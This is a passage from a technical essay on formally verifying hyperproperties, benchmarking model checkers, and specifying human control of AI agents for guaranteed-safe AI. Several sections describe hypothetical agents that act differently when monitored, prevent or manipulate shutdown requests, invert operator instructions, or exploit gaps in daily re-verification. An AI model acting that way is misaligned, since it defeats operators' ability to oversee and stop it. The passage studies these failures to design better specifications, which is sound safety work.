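The program has three variables of three bits each: a secret PIN, a public mask and a public result. A main thread compares the PIN with the mask and starts two other threads. One sets the result bits that are 1 in the mask, and the other clears the same bits. If the PIN equals the mask, the clearing thread goes second and the bits end up as 0. Otherwise, the setting thread goes second and they end up as 1. The mask then decreases, and the program halts when the mask reaches 0.

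The last value of the mask before 0 is always 001. The lowest bit of the result therefore ends as 0 if and only if the PIN is 001, so anyone who sees that 0 knows the PIN. The specification is a ∀∃ formula requiring that for every trace on which each thread runs infinitely often, there is another with a different PIN and the same final result. OmegaHyper refutes it with a trace whose PIN is 001 and whose final result is 010, because no other PIN can lead to that result.

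In a second version, the mask starts below the PIN and can only decrease, so it never equals the PIN. The result therefore does not depend on the PIN, and the specification holds.

| Stage | Leaking version | Safe version |
|---|---|---|
| States with all variables listed | 9,342 | 3,381 |
| PIN and choice of thread moved to the transitions | 731 | 349 |
| Equivalent states merged | 606 | 305 |
| Product with the formula's automaton | 2,802 | 979 |
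| Equivalent states merged again | 1,069 | 419 |

The first saving is the largest. The PIN never changes during a run, and the scheduler chooses a thread afresh at every step. AutoHyper creates separate states for each reachable combination of PIN and thread, up to 8 × 3 = 24 combinations. OmegaHyper leaves both variables out of the states and labels each transition with the combinations that allow it.

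OmegaHyper also splits the formula. The condition on the scheduler concerns only the first trace, so the tool sets it aside while building the product for the second trace. The rest of the formula needs an automaton with three states, instead of seven for the whole formula. The tool has to put the PIN back into the states here, because the PIN must stay the same throughout the second trace. This gives 3 × 606 × 8 = 14,544 possible combinations for the leaking version, of which 2,802 are reachable. Without the split and the labelled transitions, the product would have 11,187 states.

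The inclusion checker may have to consider sets of product states, so each state removed can halve the number of possible sets. For the leaking version, the maximum number of sets falls from 2^11,187 to 2^1,069. OmegaHyper decided this version in 0.7 seconds, while neither of the two earlier tools that list states finished within 1,000 seconds.

### The comparison on 120 benchmarks

Pacheco compared six tools on 120 benchmarks, using a MacBook Air with an M5 chip and 16 GB of memory. Each run had a limit of 1,000 seconds. The benchmarks came from the published collections of HyperQB (47), HyperSMV (25) and HyperLasso (48).

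HyperSMV, which Macedo and Pacheco (2025) presented in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, accepts more general model descriptions than AutoHyper. It can pass a problem to either a modified AutoHyper or a QBF solver, so it appears twice among the six tools. Pacheco co-wrote HyperSMV, HyperLasso and OmegaHyper, so an independent selection of benchmarks might give different proportions.

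| Tools | Benchmarks decided, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| OmegaHyper | 113 |
| AutoHyper and HyperSMV with AutoHyper, together | 92 |
| HyperQB, HyperSMV with QBF and HyperLasso, together | 80 |
| OmegaHyper and HyperLasso, together | 117 |

OmegaHyper solved 22 benchmarks that neither of its predecessors could, but failed on one that HyperSMV had solved. Many of the 22 are larger versions of problems that the older tools could solve at the smallest size. In one family of planning problems, for example, each additional robot adds a "for all" quantifier. As robots were added, the older tools slowed down sharply or failed, but OmegaHyper took about half a second in every case from one robot to four because it could split the formula into one part per robot.

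OmegaHyper also decided 37 benchmarks that no bounded tool could. In 34 of these, the tool had to prove that no counterexample or witness trace exists. The other three needed either a very deep search or more than one alternation. Bounded tools decided four benchmarks that OmegaHyper could not, all with a short counterexample or witness in a very large model.

OmegaHyper left seven benchmarks undecided, including three that no tool decided. Those three have 10^26 to 10^30 states, and the other four have 10^12 to 10^30. These figures count the reachable states of the joint model, which contains one copy of the system for each trace that the formula compares. For instance, the leaking PIN program has 9,342 states by itself, and two copies together have about 10^8.

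A model of a conference management system illustrates these sizes. Reviewers submit recommendations for the papers assigned to them, and an editor then decides on each paper. The specification, generalized noninterference, requires that what a reviewer sees be compatible with any recommendations on the other papers. It holds if the editor may adopt any recommendation made for the paper being decided, but fails if the editor may also adopt recommendations made for other papers.

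| Reviewers and papers | Editor's choice | Joint states | OmegaHyper | HyperLasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | from this paper's recommendations | 10^14 | holds, 84 s | no verdict |
| 2 and 2 | from any paper's recommendations | 10^15 | violated, 729 s | violated, 0.5 s |
| 3 and 3 | from this paper's recommendations | 10^26 | no verdict | no verdict |
| 3 and 3 | from any paper's recommendations | 10^28 | no verdict | violated, 1.7 s |

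With three reviewers and three papers, a bounded tool finds the leak in under two seconds, but no tool can prove the safe version safe. OmegaHyper runs out of time or memory while listing the states, before it checks anything. For the largest benchmarks in two other families, the obstacle is how many values there are for variables that never change during a run. OmegaHyper leaves these variables out of the states at first, but the final check has to go through their values.

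For bounded tools, search depth matters more than the number of states. In one family of robot problems, the joint models have only 10^6 to 10^7 states, but the required search depth grows sixfold. HyperLasso timed out on the two largest problems, while OmegaHyper took about two seconds on each.

### More than one alternation

All but two of the 120 benchmarks have at most one quantifier alternation. The other two, both about synthesising a mapping, have two alternations (∃∀∀∃∃). OmegaHyper solved them in 0.3 and 0.8 seconds, but their models are tiny. The joint models for five traces have about 10^5 and 10^10 states, or roughly 10 and 100 states per trace.

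The main evidence for longer quantifier prefixes is a 2023 experiment by Beutner and Finkbeiner. They ran AutoHyper on random models with random formulas that had one to four alternations, and timed each complementation. Each complementation took barely longer than the one before, and sometimes less time, although in the worst case it takes exponentially longer. More alternations increased the total time, but far less than the theory suggests. They concluded that checking such formulas is less infeasible than the bounds imply, "at least on randomly generated test cases".

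Random formulas are weak evidence about the formulas that people would want to check. In the formulas used to prove the lower bounds, every quantifier has a precise role, such as describing a counter whose length depends on the previous counter. A random formula almost certainly lacks this kind of structure. Removing one of its quantifiers may also leave an automaton that accepts every sequence or none. All later complementations are then easy, which would explain why some of them took less time than earlier ones.

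The random models may also have made the task easier. In a related test by Beutner and Finkbeiner, each state had about ten randomly chosen successors, so a trace probably had many possible partners. A specification of an operator's influence, such as the stronger version of E, would be a better test. Pacheco lists a larger collection of benchmarks with several alternations as future work.

### Finding violations in programs

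Some tools follow the paths through a program's code instead of listing its states. Symbolic execution runs a program with unknowns in place of concrete inputs and collects the conditions under which each path is taken. A bug finder can show that a trace property fails by exploring only a few paths, but to show that a ∀∃ formula fails, it must also rule out every possible partner for the trace chosen for the ∀ quantifier.

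*Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (Correnson, Nießen and colleagues, 2024) combines two symbolic executions to find violations of ∀∃ properties. The first explores the paths for the "for all" trace one at a time. The second produces a formula stating that no path gives a matching "exists" trace. An SMT solver then looks for inputs that satisfy both this formula and the conditions of the path chosen by the first execution.

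One example is a program that counts votes for candidates A and B. By mistake, a vote for B sets B's total to A's total plus one. The specification requires that for every run there is another with the two totals swapped. The program violates this because a single vote for B can put B ahead whatever the earlier votes were, but a vote for A cannot do the same for A. Checking the specification therefore reveals the bug, even though the specification doesn't describe how to count votes.

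Correnson and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic execution for refuting ∀∃ hyperproperties*, tested their tool on 30 small programs from earlier work. It found 14 of the 15 violations, each in less than 0.2 seconds. It missed the one in a program that can loop forever before reaching the point where the specification compares the traces. The tool cannot prove in general that a formula holds, but it verified 14 of the 15 programs without a violation because those 14 have only finitely many paths to check.

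They also compared the tool with AutoHyper and HyperQB on 56 versions of a harder problem involving two programs. In the first program, a number y grows at an increasing rate. In the second, a limit can rise by at most 1 per round. The formula requires that for every run of the first program, some run of the second always keeps the limit at or above y. It is false because y eventually exceeds any such limit, though a higher starting limit delays the violation.

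Symbolic execution refuted every version in less than 30 seconds. HyperQB approached or exceeded the 30-minute limit on the harder versions. AutoHyper needed more than 1,024 gigabytes of memory on some versions, although no variable in the comparison goes above 65 before the violation. This is possibly because AutoHyper replaces a comparison between two traces with a separate proposition for each value, which makes the automata harder to process even if the model has few states.

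The number of paths limits this method. A program with 1,024 path combinations took 5.7 seconds to check, and a similar program with 2,048 took 10.7 seconds. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### Which limit comes first

On the available benchmarks, the size of the state space limits tools before the number of quantifier alternations does. All seven benchmarks that OmegaHyper left undecided have exactly one alternation and at least 10^12 joint states. But nobody has tested the tools on realistic specifications with two or more alternations and models of even moderate size, so the number of alternations may limit them nearly as soon.

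The first alternation is also a large part of why the size limit is so low. The biggest joint models that OmegaHyper handled for formulas with two traces have about 10^13 states. If both copies are equally large, each has roughly three million states, which 22 Boolean variables can encode. For formulas with only "for all" quantifiers, MCHyper could handle two copies of the I2C bus master, each with 254 one-bit memory cells, because it passed the pair to a hardware model checker, which never has to list the states.

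The comparison is rough, because the models differ and few of them use every combination of values their variables allow. But a designer who replaces U with E can expect the largest model that a tool can fully verify to shrink from hundreds of variables to a few dozen at most. The stop-request model, with six variables and up to 4,096 pairs of states, is small enough for current tools to check easily, since OmegaHyper solved benchmarks of that size in less than two seconds. With 100 variables that all change freely, the tools could realistically only search for counterexamples.

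## Does a finite time horizon lower the cost?

Developers can shrink a verification problem by limiting the period that the guarantee covers. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest deploying an AI system for a limited time, after which the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it for redeployment. They expect the time limit to shorten the outputs that need checking, "thereby reducing the complexity of verification".

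A model with a finite time horizon has no loops, except that each trace repeats its last state forever. Without other loops, alternations between "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers add far less to the cost of verification.

### Trees and acyclic graphs

*The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2018) analyses two kinds of model without loops. In a tree, branches never merge, so each trace ends in its own leaf and a tree with n states has at most n traces. In an acyclic graph, branches can merge, so a few states can produce many traces. If an outside event may or may not occur at each of 20 steps, there are 2^20 possible traces (roughly a million). A tree needs a leaf for each of them, while an acyclic graph can produce them all with only about 40 states.

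The table shows how the cost grows with the model when the formula is fixed.

| Formula | Tree | Acyclic graph |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | L-complete | NL-complete |
| k = 1, starting with "there exists" | L-complete | NP-complete |
| k = 1, starting with "for all" | L-complete | coNP-complete |
| k ≥ 1, starting with "there exists" | L-complete | Σₖᴾ-complete |
| k ≥ 1, starting with "for all" | L-complete | Πₖᴾ-complete |

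L is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve with memory proportional to log n. The classes Σₖᴾ and Πₖᴾ are the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. They allow k rounds of guessing, alternating between "some guess works" and "every guess works", followed by a check in polynomial time. Σ₁ᴾ is NP and Π₁ᴾ is coNP. All levels lie within PSPACE, and the problem is PSPACE-complete on acyclic graphs if k has no limit.

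On a tree, a program can use one counter per quantifier to record which leaf it is checking, and two more for each "until" to record positions. Each counter takes about log n bits, however often the quantifiers alternate. The running time can still be long, because three quantifiers over a million leaves give 10^18 combinations of traces.

### Guessing instead of complementing

In a model with loops, the shortest counterexample to E can be exponentially long, because the set of candidate partners can change exponentially many times before it repeats. Every trace of an acyclic graph with n states reaches its last state in fewer than n steps, so a nondeterministic machine can guess and write down a whole trace.

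To refute E, the machine guesses a trace π and then searches the model for a partner. The search only needs to track which state the partner has reached and whether its stopping has differed from π's. This graph search takes polynomial time and needs no complement automaton. E is therefore in coNP on acyclic graphs, whereas it is PSPACE-complete on general ones.

The stronger version of E, with the quantifiers ∀π∃π'∀π'', needs guesses for both π and π' before the graph search for π'', so it is in Π₂ᴾ. In general, each switch between ∀ and ∃ adds a round of guessing instead of an exponential, and the graph search handles the innermost block of quantifiers without a guess.

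E can still be hard to check on acyclic graphs, as a variant of the earlier construction shows. Part A again allows every sequence of events, using only two states per step. Part B now has one branch for each rule in a list, such as "an event at step 3 and none at step 7", and each branch allows only the sequences that fit its rule. E is true exactly when every sequence fits at least one rule, and deciding this is coNP-complete. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner use the same shape as part A, a chain of "repeated diamonds", in their hardness proof, because a single quantified trace can then encode many Boolean values.

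If the formula is part of the input, the complexity of checking formulas with k quantifier alternations generally rises one level in the polynomial hierarchy, to Σₖ₊₁ᴾ or Πₖ₊₁ᴾ, for both trees and acyclic graphs. For trees, the hardness proof needs only a model with two traces, one for "true" and one for "false", so each trace quantifier sets one Boolean variable.

### Ten steps of the stop-request model

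A program can limit an explicit model to h steps by copying each state once per step. This produces an acyclic graph with about |S| × h nodes, where |S| is the number of states. For the stop-request model with h = 10, the graph has one initial node and ten layers of up to 64 nodes each, for a total of at most 641.

A tree can be far larger. If every state can lead to all 64 states, the tree has 64^10 leaves, or about 1.2 × 10^18. With only two successors per state, it would have 1,024. A counter for 64^10 leaves takes 60 bits, the same as writing down ten states of six bits each, so the small memory bound for trees is less of an advantage than it looks.

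For I, unrolling an explicit model only adds work, because a search of the original 64 states already covers every horizon. For E, checking one proposed counterexample requires searching about 1,300 combinations of a node and a same-or-different bit. But there are up to 2^60 candidate traces, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 37 years, though a good tool would avoid trying most of them.

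Copying each state is infeasible for a succinct model with 100 variables, since each layer could have 2^100 nodes. A verifier can copy the variables instead, which takes 1,000 unknown bits per trace for ten steps. Checking I then becomes a SAT problem, and checking E becomes a quantified Boolean formula problem, as in bounded model checking. Even with π fixed, finding its partner is now a SAT problem, which adds one more round of guessing.

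| Specification | Explicit, no time limit | Explicit, h steps | Succinct, no time limit | Succinct, h steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, T, U | NL-complete | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete | coNP-complete |
| E | PSPACE-complete | coNP-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete |

These entries assume that h is at most polynomial in the length of the model's description. If h can be as large as 2^n, checking I on a succinct model is PSPACE-complete again, because 2^n steps are enough to get to every reachable state.

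The drop for E is more striking. When there is no time limit, E on succinct models provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, but with a short limit it would have one if P equaled NP.

### Quantifying over sets of traces

A time limit also makes some undecidable problems decidable. Second-order HyperLTL, which can express common knowledge by quantifying over sets of traces, is one of them. In January 2026 Finkbeiner and colleagues gave these bounds in the size of the model:

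| Sets the formula can use | Tree | Acyclic graph |
|---|---|---|
| Sets that grow by a fixed rule | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Any sets | in PSPACE | in EXPSPACE |

On a tree with n states, a program can represent a set of traces by marking leaves, which takes at most n bits. In the check for common knowledge, every round except the last adds at least one trace to the set, so the check takes at most about n rounds. An acyclic graph can have up to 2^n traces, and the algorithm first unrolls it into an exponentially larger tree, which explains the extra exponential.

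Checking common knowledge on a tree takes polynomial time for a fixed formula, because it only requires growing sets by a fixed rule.

### Verdicts near the cut-off

In a model cut off after ten steps, "eventually" means "by step 10". T is then false if the operator can request a stop at step 10 while the agent is running, even if the agent would always stop at step 11. An engineer would have to exempt late requests or write a deadline into the specification.

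A cut-off can also make a false specification true. In the last example used to explain complementation, an outside event follows every temporary stop, so the trace that stays in the initial state forever has no partner and E is false. If the model ends after ten steps, that trace can have a partner that stops at step 10, because the event that would have ruled the partner out falls outside the model. All the other traces have partners too, so E is true of the shortened model. The result for ten steps therefore doesn't establish whether E is true without a time limit.

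A violation of I or U within ten steps is also a violation in the full model, but a proof that either property holds for ten steps doesn't cover step 11. Suppose the stop channel fails one step after the agent takes action a without monitoring. An agent that waits until step 10 to do so satisfies I for all ten steps, and the channel fails at step 11.

### Checking only what has already happened

Runtime monitoring checks only the traces a running system has produced so far. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner studied trees and acyclic graphs mainly because monitors store their logs in these forms. A tree merges the common beginnings of traces, and an acyclic graph also merges their common endings, which saves space but can make checking harder.

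Their example is a leak that Bonakdarpour noticed in EDAS, a conference management system. An author's web page listed two papers still awaiting a decision. The "Session" column showed "not yet assigned" for one and was empty for the other. At another conference, the column differed in the same way between an accepted and a rejected paper, so the author could infer both pending decisions. A monitor can find this leak by comparing rows, though no single row reveals it.

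They also describe a policy with three alternations (∀∃∀∃), which tolerates a leak if the conference chair could have reached the same decisions without causing one. It is L-complete on trees and, by their theorem, in Π₃ᴾ on acyclic graphs. (Their discussion of the example puts it one level higher.)

A monitor for a trace property can usually discard each trace after checking it, but a monitor for U has to keep every trace because the next one may conflict with any earlier one. A million runs produce about 5 × 10^11 pairs to compare, although Finkbeiner describes ways to skip many of them, for instance when a specification is symmetric.

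Monitoring takes little computation because it checks only the observed traces, not every trace the system could produce. If the log contains the traces p and q from the first example, U is false of the system, whatever else the system does. But a million traces that agree do not show that U is true, since the next one may disagree. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) proves more generally that no finite set of observations can confirm a formula with only "for all" quantifiers, unless the formula is true of every possible system.

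For E, a monitor can give neither verdict. A trace without a partner may get one in a later run, and a later trace may lack a partner. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, work out exactly when this happens for formulas of the form ∀π∃π'. G F, where F here stands for a condition on the two traces' present states. No monitor can ever reach a verdict if and only if F has two features:

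- Some state does not satisfy F when paired with itself. Otherwise every trace could be its own partner, and the formula would always be true.
- Every state satisfies F when paired with some state. Otherwise a single trace could refute the formula.

Noninference has both features. A state with a secret input cannot be paired with itself, but it can be paired with a state that has the same public values and no secret input. Monitoring alone can therefore never detect a violation of noninference.

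Both groups work around this by giving the monitor information about traces it has not seen. Stucki and colleagues combine the log with symbolic execution of the program, though their monitor may still return "unknown". Chalupa and colleagues use generators, which are functions that construct possible traces. If a generator covers everything the system can do and still yields no partner for an observed trace, the violation is certain. This check is easier than verifying E because the observed trace is fixed and only the partner must be found. However, the generator must describe the whole system correctly, as a world model must in guaranteed-safe AI.

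### Does limited deployment help?

Dalrymple and colleagues are right about complexity if the period has few steps. A finite horizon helps most with specifications such as E and least with invariants, because a short inductive invariant can cover unlimited time with three SAT checks.

But a short deployment can have many steps. An agent that acts ten times a second takes 864,000 steps in a day. With 100 variables, one trace then has 86.4 million unknown bits, and E compares two traces. The problem is still in Π₂ᴾ, but that does little to make an instance this large practical to solve, especially as bounded tools already struggle at greater search depths. A coarser model with one step per minute would need only 144,000 bits per trace, but it would ignore what happens within each minute.

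A shorter period makes the guarantee more reliable, even if it doesn't lower the cost. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but 42% for 864,000.

Effects after the cut-off are a harder problem, because the same proposal requires the world model to cover "all potential future effects" relevant to the specification. An agent deployed for one day may start something that causes harm a month later, so the model must cover more than that day. The period after the cut-off can still be easier to verify because the agent no longer acts, but this requires a separate proof, without a time limit, that the shutdown or safe mode works. Dalrymple and colleagues note that some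 systems, such as the controller of a moving car, cannot simply switch off and need a trustworthy backup.

A verifier that renews its approval every day can also miss violations of hyperproperties. Suppose it checks U each morning, starting from the agent's actual state. On Monday the agent records whether it is under monitoring, and on Tuesday it uses this record to decide whether to take action a. Monday's check passes because the record does not affect any action yet. Tuesday's check passes because all the traces it compares start with the same record. But U is false over the two days together. To find the violation, Tuesday's check would have to start from every pair of states that two Monday traces with the same requests could have reached by the end of the day.

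## What would a specification of human control ask of a guaranteed-safe AI verifier?

Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI place few limits on the choice of specification. Dalrymple and colleagues allow formulas of probabilistic temporal logic, causal counterfactual queries (what would have happened if the agent had acted differently) and hyperproperties. They add that reward functions, the usual way to state goals in reinforcement learning, typically cannot express these. They formally define a specification as any function that takes a policy (a rule for choosing the agent's actions) and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. Because the function takes the whole model as input, it can compare traces or depend on which outcomes each player can force. All the formulas in the earlier sections fit this definition.

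The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme that grew out of the same ideas. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann plans for probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to a counterfactual in which the system does nothing. Ammann also aims to drop the assumption that state spaces are finite, discrete or finite-dimensional, and to require only σ-compactness, a mild condition that continuous quantities such as voltage and temperature satisfy. The complexity bounds for finite models do not cover such world models, and even checking invariants is undecidable for some of them.

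Neither proposal settles on a formula for human control, so a designer has to choose one.

### Sorting the candidates by logical form

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define control for the case of a single request to shut down. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if three conditions hold:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down if the human requests it.
- Vigilance: the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the agent continue has a lower expected value than shutting it down.
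- Caution: shutting the agent down has an expected value of at least zero, the neutral level, so the agent cannot protect itself by becoming indispensable.

They prove that such an agent has a non-negative expected value for the human.

The weak version of obedience covers only requests that actually occur, so an agent can satisfy it by making sure that nobody asks. T has the same gap. The full version is counterfactual and requires the agent to shut down even if someone intervened to make the human ask when they would otherwise have kept quiet.

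A verifier can often check the full version with a formula that takes as little computation to check as T. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically, which means the model lists each person's possible behaviours and the specification must hold for all of them. If the operator in the model may request a stop at any moment, whatever has happened before, then every situation has a continuation with a request, and T covers all of these continuations.

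Vigilance is harder to check, because it compares two expected values for every sequence of observations the human might make. This is arithmetic for a single decision, but no general algorithm can do it for unlimited histories. Azaria Paz showed in 1971 that no algorithm can always decide whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some input word with more than a given probability, and a model can encode that problem in what an observer should conclude from a sequence of observations. Vigilance and caution also refer to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt note that a developer who had this function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions.

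The table sorts the candidates for the stop-request model. The costs are for succinct finite models and a fixed formula. The row on enforcing a stop assumes the operator sees the whole state.

| What the designer wants | Form | Switches between trace quantifiers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stop channel stays intact | I, an invariant | none | PSPACE-complete |
| The agent obeys requests | T, a trace property | none | PSPACE-complete |
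| A stop stays reachable | B, branching-time | none, though "all paths" alternates with "some path" | PSPACE-complete |
| Monitoring does not affect conduct | U, on pairs of traces | none | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, for an agent that makes random choices | every trace has an unmonitored counterpart | one | in EXPSPACE |
| The agent could have stopped at a different time | E | one | EXPSPACE-complete |
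| The operator could have changed when the agent stops | the stronger version of E | two | in 2-EXPSPACE |
| The operator can enforce a stop | a game, in ATL | none, though the players' moves alternate | EXPTIME-complete |
| The agent causes no harm that inaction would have avoided | pairs of traces | none | in PSPACE |
| Harm is hardly more likely than under inaction | two probabilities | none | exponential time |

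Only three of the ten need a switch between "for all traces" and "there exists a trace".

U is stricter than its row suggests, because it also forbids the agent to react to outside events, and few useful agents could comply. This variant forbids only reactions to monitoring and other facts that are neither requests nor outside events:

∀π∀π'. (a_π ↔ a_π') W ¬((r_π ↔ r_π') ∧ (e_π ↔ e_π'))

The cost is the same. However, both versions fail for an agent that makes random choices, as a language model does when it samples its output, because two runs can then differ by chance. The designer could instead require every run to have an unmonitored counterpart with the same conduct:

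∀π∃π'. G(¬m_π' ∧ (r_π ↔ r_π') ∧ (e_π ↔ e_π') ∧ (a_π ↔ a_π'))

This is essentially noninference, with monitoring as the secret, and it needs one quantifier alternation. It is also very weak. An agent that takes action *a* 1% of the time when monitored and 99% of the time otherwise can satisfy it, because each sequence of actions remains possible in both cases. Comparing the two probabilities, as in the relational properties of Gerlach and colleagues, would reveal the difference without any alternation.

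### Harm compared with doing nothing

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm based on causal models. Roughly, an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default level and another action would have led to a better outcome.

The definition contains a "there exists", but the specification requires the absence of harm, and negation turns "some alternative" into "every alternative". Suppose the harm in question is a failure of the stop channel, and the only alternative considered is never to take action a. The specification is then:

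∀π∀π'. G((r_π ↔ r_π') ∧ (e_π ↔ e_π') ∧ ¬a_π' ∧ c_π') → G c_π

If the channel survives on a run where the agent never acts, it must also survive on every run with the same requests and outside events. A verifier can check this on two copies of the model, as it does for U.

The formula has two pitfalls. First, if the model contains only the agent's actual policy, and that policy takes action a at some point in every run, then no run qualifies as π' and the formula is trivially true. The designer therefore has to add a do-nothing policy to the model. Second, if the channel sometimes fails by chance, for reasons that the variable e does not record, the verifier will find one run where the channel failed and another where it survived, and will report a violation even if the agent is harmless. The probability limit in ARIA's thesis suits models with such chance failures better.

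### Why E may be the wrong formula

Checking E takes exponentially more memory than checking U in the worst case, but E may still fail to express control. An agent that ignores the operator and decides freely at each step whether to stop or continue satisfies E, because for every run there is another with the same outside events in which the agent stops at a different time. That difference comes entirely from the agent's own choices. The agent also satisfies B, since it can always choose to stop.

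The stronger version of E excludes this agent by requiring that the operator's requests guarantee a difference. This adds a second quantifier alternation, and an agent that always does the opposite of what the operator asks can still satisfy it. Carey and Everitt discuss such an agent, a chatbot that manipulates the human's instruction and then inverts it. The chatbot works out what the human really values, so it shuts down when the human would want it to. But if the human comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's expected value falls to −1, whereas shutting down would give 0.

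A designer can get more than the stronger version of E from three much cheaper conditions:

- T: every request leads to a stop.
- ¬s W r: the agent does not stop before the first request.
- Free requests: from every reachable state, the next moment can bring any combination of a request or none and an outside event or none.

To see that these imply the stronger version of E, suppose the operator makes no request at position 0, and take any trace π.

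If π contains a request, then by T it also contains a stop. Since requests are free, some trace π' has the same outside events as π but no requests. The second condition rules out a stop on every such trace, so all of them differ from π in whether a stop occurs.

If π contains no request, the agent never stops on it. Then let π' have the same outside events as π and a request at position 1. By T, the agent stops on every trace with those events and requests, so these traces all differ from π again.

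The first two conditions are trace properties. The third contains a "there exists" that concerns only a single step, so the verifier never has to track sets of candidate partners. All three checks are in PSPACE, whereas the general algorithm for the stronger version of E can need doubly exponential memory. The three conditions also fix the direction of the operator's influence, so they exclude the agent that inverts its instructions.

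These conditions are sufficient for the stronger version of E but not necessary. An agent that switches itself off when it finishes its task violates the second condition, even if it obeys every request. The designer would have to forbid this behaviour or look for a weaker condition that still supports the proof.

### What a conservative world model preserves

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model, if feasible, to over-approximate future effects. When engineers are unsure whether something can happen, the model allows it. The model then includes every real trace, but it may also include traces that never occur in reality.

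One way to get such a model is to build what Dalrymple and colleagues call a sound abstraction. This is a simplified version of the real system in which each real state corresponds to one or more abstract states, and every real step has a matching abstract step. Following a real run and picking a matching abstract state at each moment gives a run of the model. If matching states agree on all the variables in the specification, the two runs have the same trace.

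Going from a conservative model to reality removes traces, as refinement does, so formulas with only "for all" quantifiers carry over. Any group of real traces is also a group of the model's traces, which the verifier has already checked. I, T, U and the harm formula all carry over in this way. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), a work on secure compilation, uses the term "subset-closed" for hyperproperties that survive the removal of traces. Clarkson and Schneider show that all safety hyperproperties are subset-closed.

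A conservative model can cause false alarms, and U is especially prone to them. If the model omits a fact that determines the agent's action, it has to allow both choices. Two runs of the model can then have the same requests but different actions, even though the real agent is consistent.

With E, the opposite error can occur. Suppose the real agent never stops, but the engineers are unsure of this and allow for a stop at position 1. No requests or outside events occur.

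| Trace | Position 0 | Position 1 and after | Occurs in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | c | c | yes |
| y | c | c, s | no |

In the model, x and y are each other's partners, so E is true. In reality, x is the only trace and has no partner, so E is false. I and U are true in both cases. The problem arises because both quantifiers range over the traces of the same model, as the semantics in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) makes explicit, so a trace that the engineers added out of caution can serve as a witness.

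Leaving out doubtful traces does not solve the problem. Suppose x and y are both real, but the model omits a third real trace, z, on which an outside event occurs at position 1. E is then true of the model but false in reality, because z has no partner.

B can fail in the same way as E. In the five-state model with a failing channel, adding recovery transitions made B true. If those transitions are only a cautious guess, the real system may be unable to recover.

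In the game, it is safe to give the agent extra moves, because the operator's strategy must then work against more behaviours, but extra moves for the operator are unsafe, because the winning strategy may use a move that the real operator does not have. Modelling people by nondeterminism adds such moves. The modelled operator can request a stop at any moment, even if the real agent would have persuaded the operator not to, or locked the control room.

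A comparison with inaction needs similar care. Suppose the true probability of harm is 2% with the agent and 1% without it, and the specification allows an increase of half a percentage point. If a cautious modeller rounds both figures up to 3%, the difference is zero and the agent passes when it should fail. If the model instead gives a range for each figure, the verifier can subtract the lowest probability without the agent from the highest probability with it. If the ranges contain the true values, any agent that passes this test actually meets the limit.

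### Making sure that the witness is real

The most direct remedy is to use two models. The larger contains every real trace and perhaps some others, and the smaller contains only traces that certainly can occur. The verifier takes each π from the larger model and looks for a partner π' in the smaller one. If it always finds one, E really holds, because every real trace is in the larger model and every partner is real. In the example, the smaller model contains only x, so the verifier finds no partner for x and does not approve the agent. This check has the same worst-case complexity as checking E, but someone has to establish which traces certainly can occur. A drill in which the operator presses the button and the agent stops is good evidence for one such trace, but drills are not enough to establish a partner for every possible sequence of outside events.

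Another approach is to require the specification to hold separately for each possible version of the world, as Dalrymple and colleagues do for the possible behaviours of people. If the engineers do not know whether the agent's stopping mechanism works, they can add a variable that records whether it does and never changes during a run. They then require each trace and its partner to have the same value for this variable. Trace x with a broken mechanism then has no partner, so the verifier reports that E is not guaranteed.

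Each unknown fact adds one variable and no quantifier alternation, so the method works well for a few unknowns. It handles human behavior badly, because specifying whether the operator presses the button after each of 2^20 possible observations takes about a million bits.

A related idea comes from research on concurrent programs, where programmers often reason about a simple abstract object, such as a queue, and later replace it with a faster, more complicated one. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) notes that the usual notion of a correct replacement does not preserve hyperproperties in general, and introduces a stronger one that does. The hyperproperty here applies to the traces that remain after a scheduler has settled the open choices, so a witness must come from those same traces. The stronger notion is equivalent to forward simulation, in which the abstract object can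 match each step of the replacement without knowing the later steps.

*On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for infinite traces, forward simulation alone does not preserve hyperliveness, the counterpart of liveness for hyperproperties. Adding a progress requirement is enough to preserve it.

A verifier can also build the witness step by step while working with a simplified model. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) does this for programs with infinitely many states. Its tool, HyPA, records only whether chosen conditions hold, such as "x has the same value in both runs". As in the strategy method described earlier, an opponent builds the "for all" traces and the verifier responds with the "exists" traces.

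The verifier in HyPA may rule out some of the next abstract states only if the real program can always avoid them. This means that for every real state that fits the current abstract state, and every real step of the "for all" traces, the "exists" traces must have a real step into one of the remaining states. An SMT solver checks this one-step condition. The simplified model therefore keeps all the opponent's moves but only the verifier's moves that are certain to be available.

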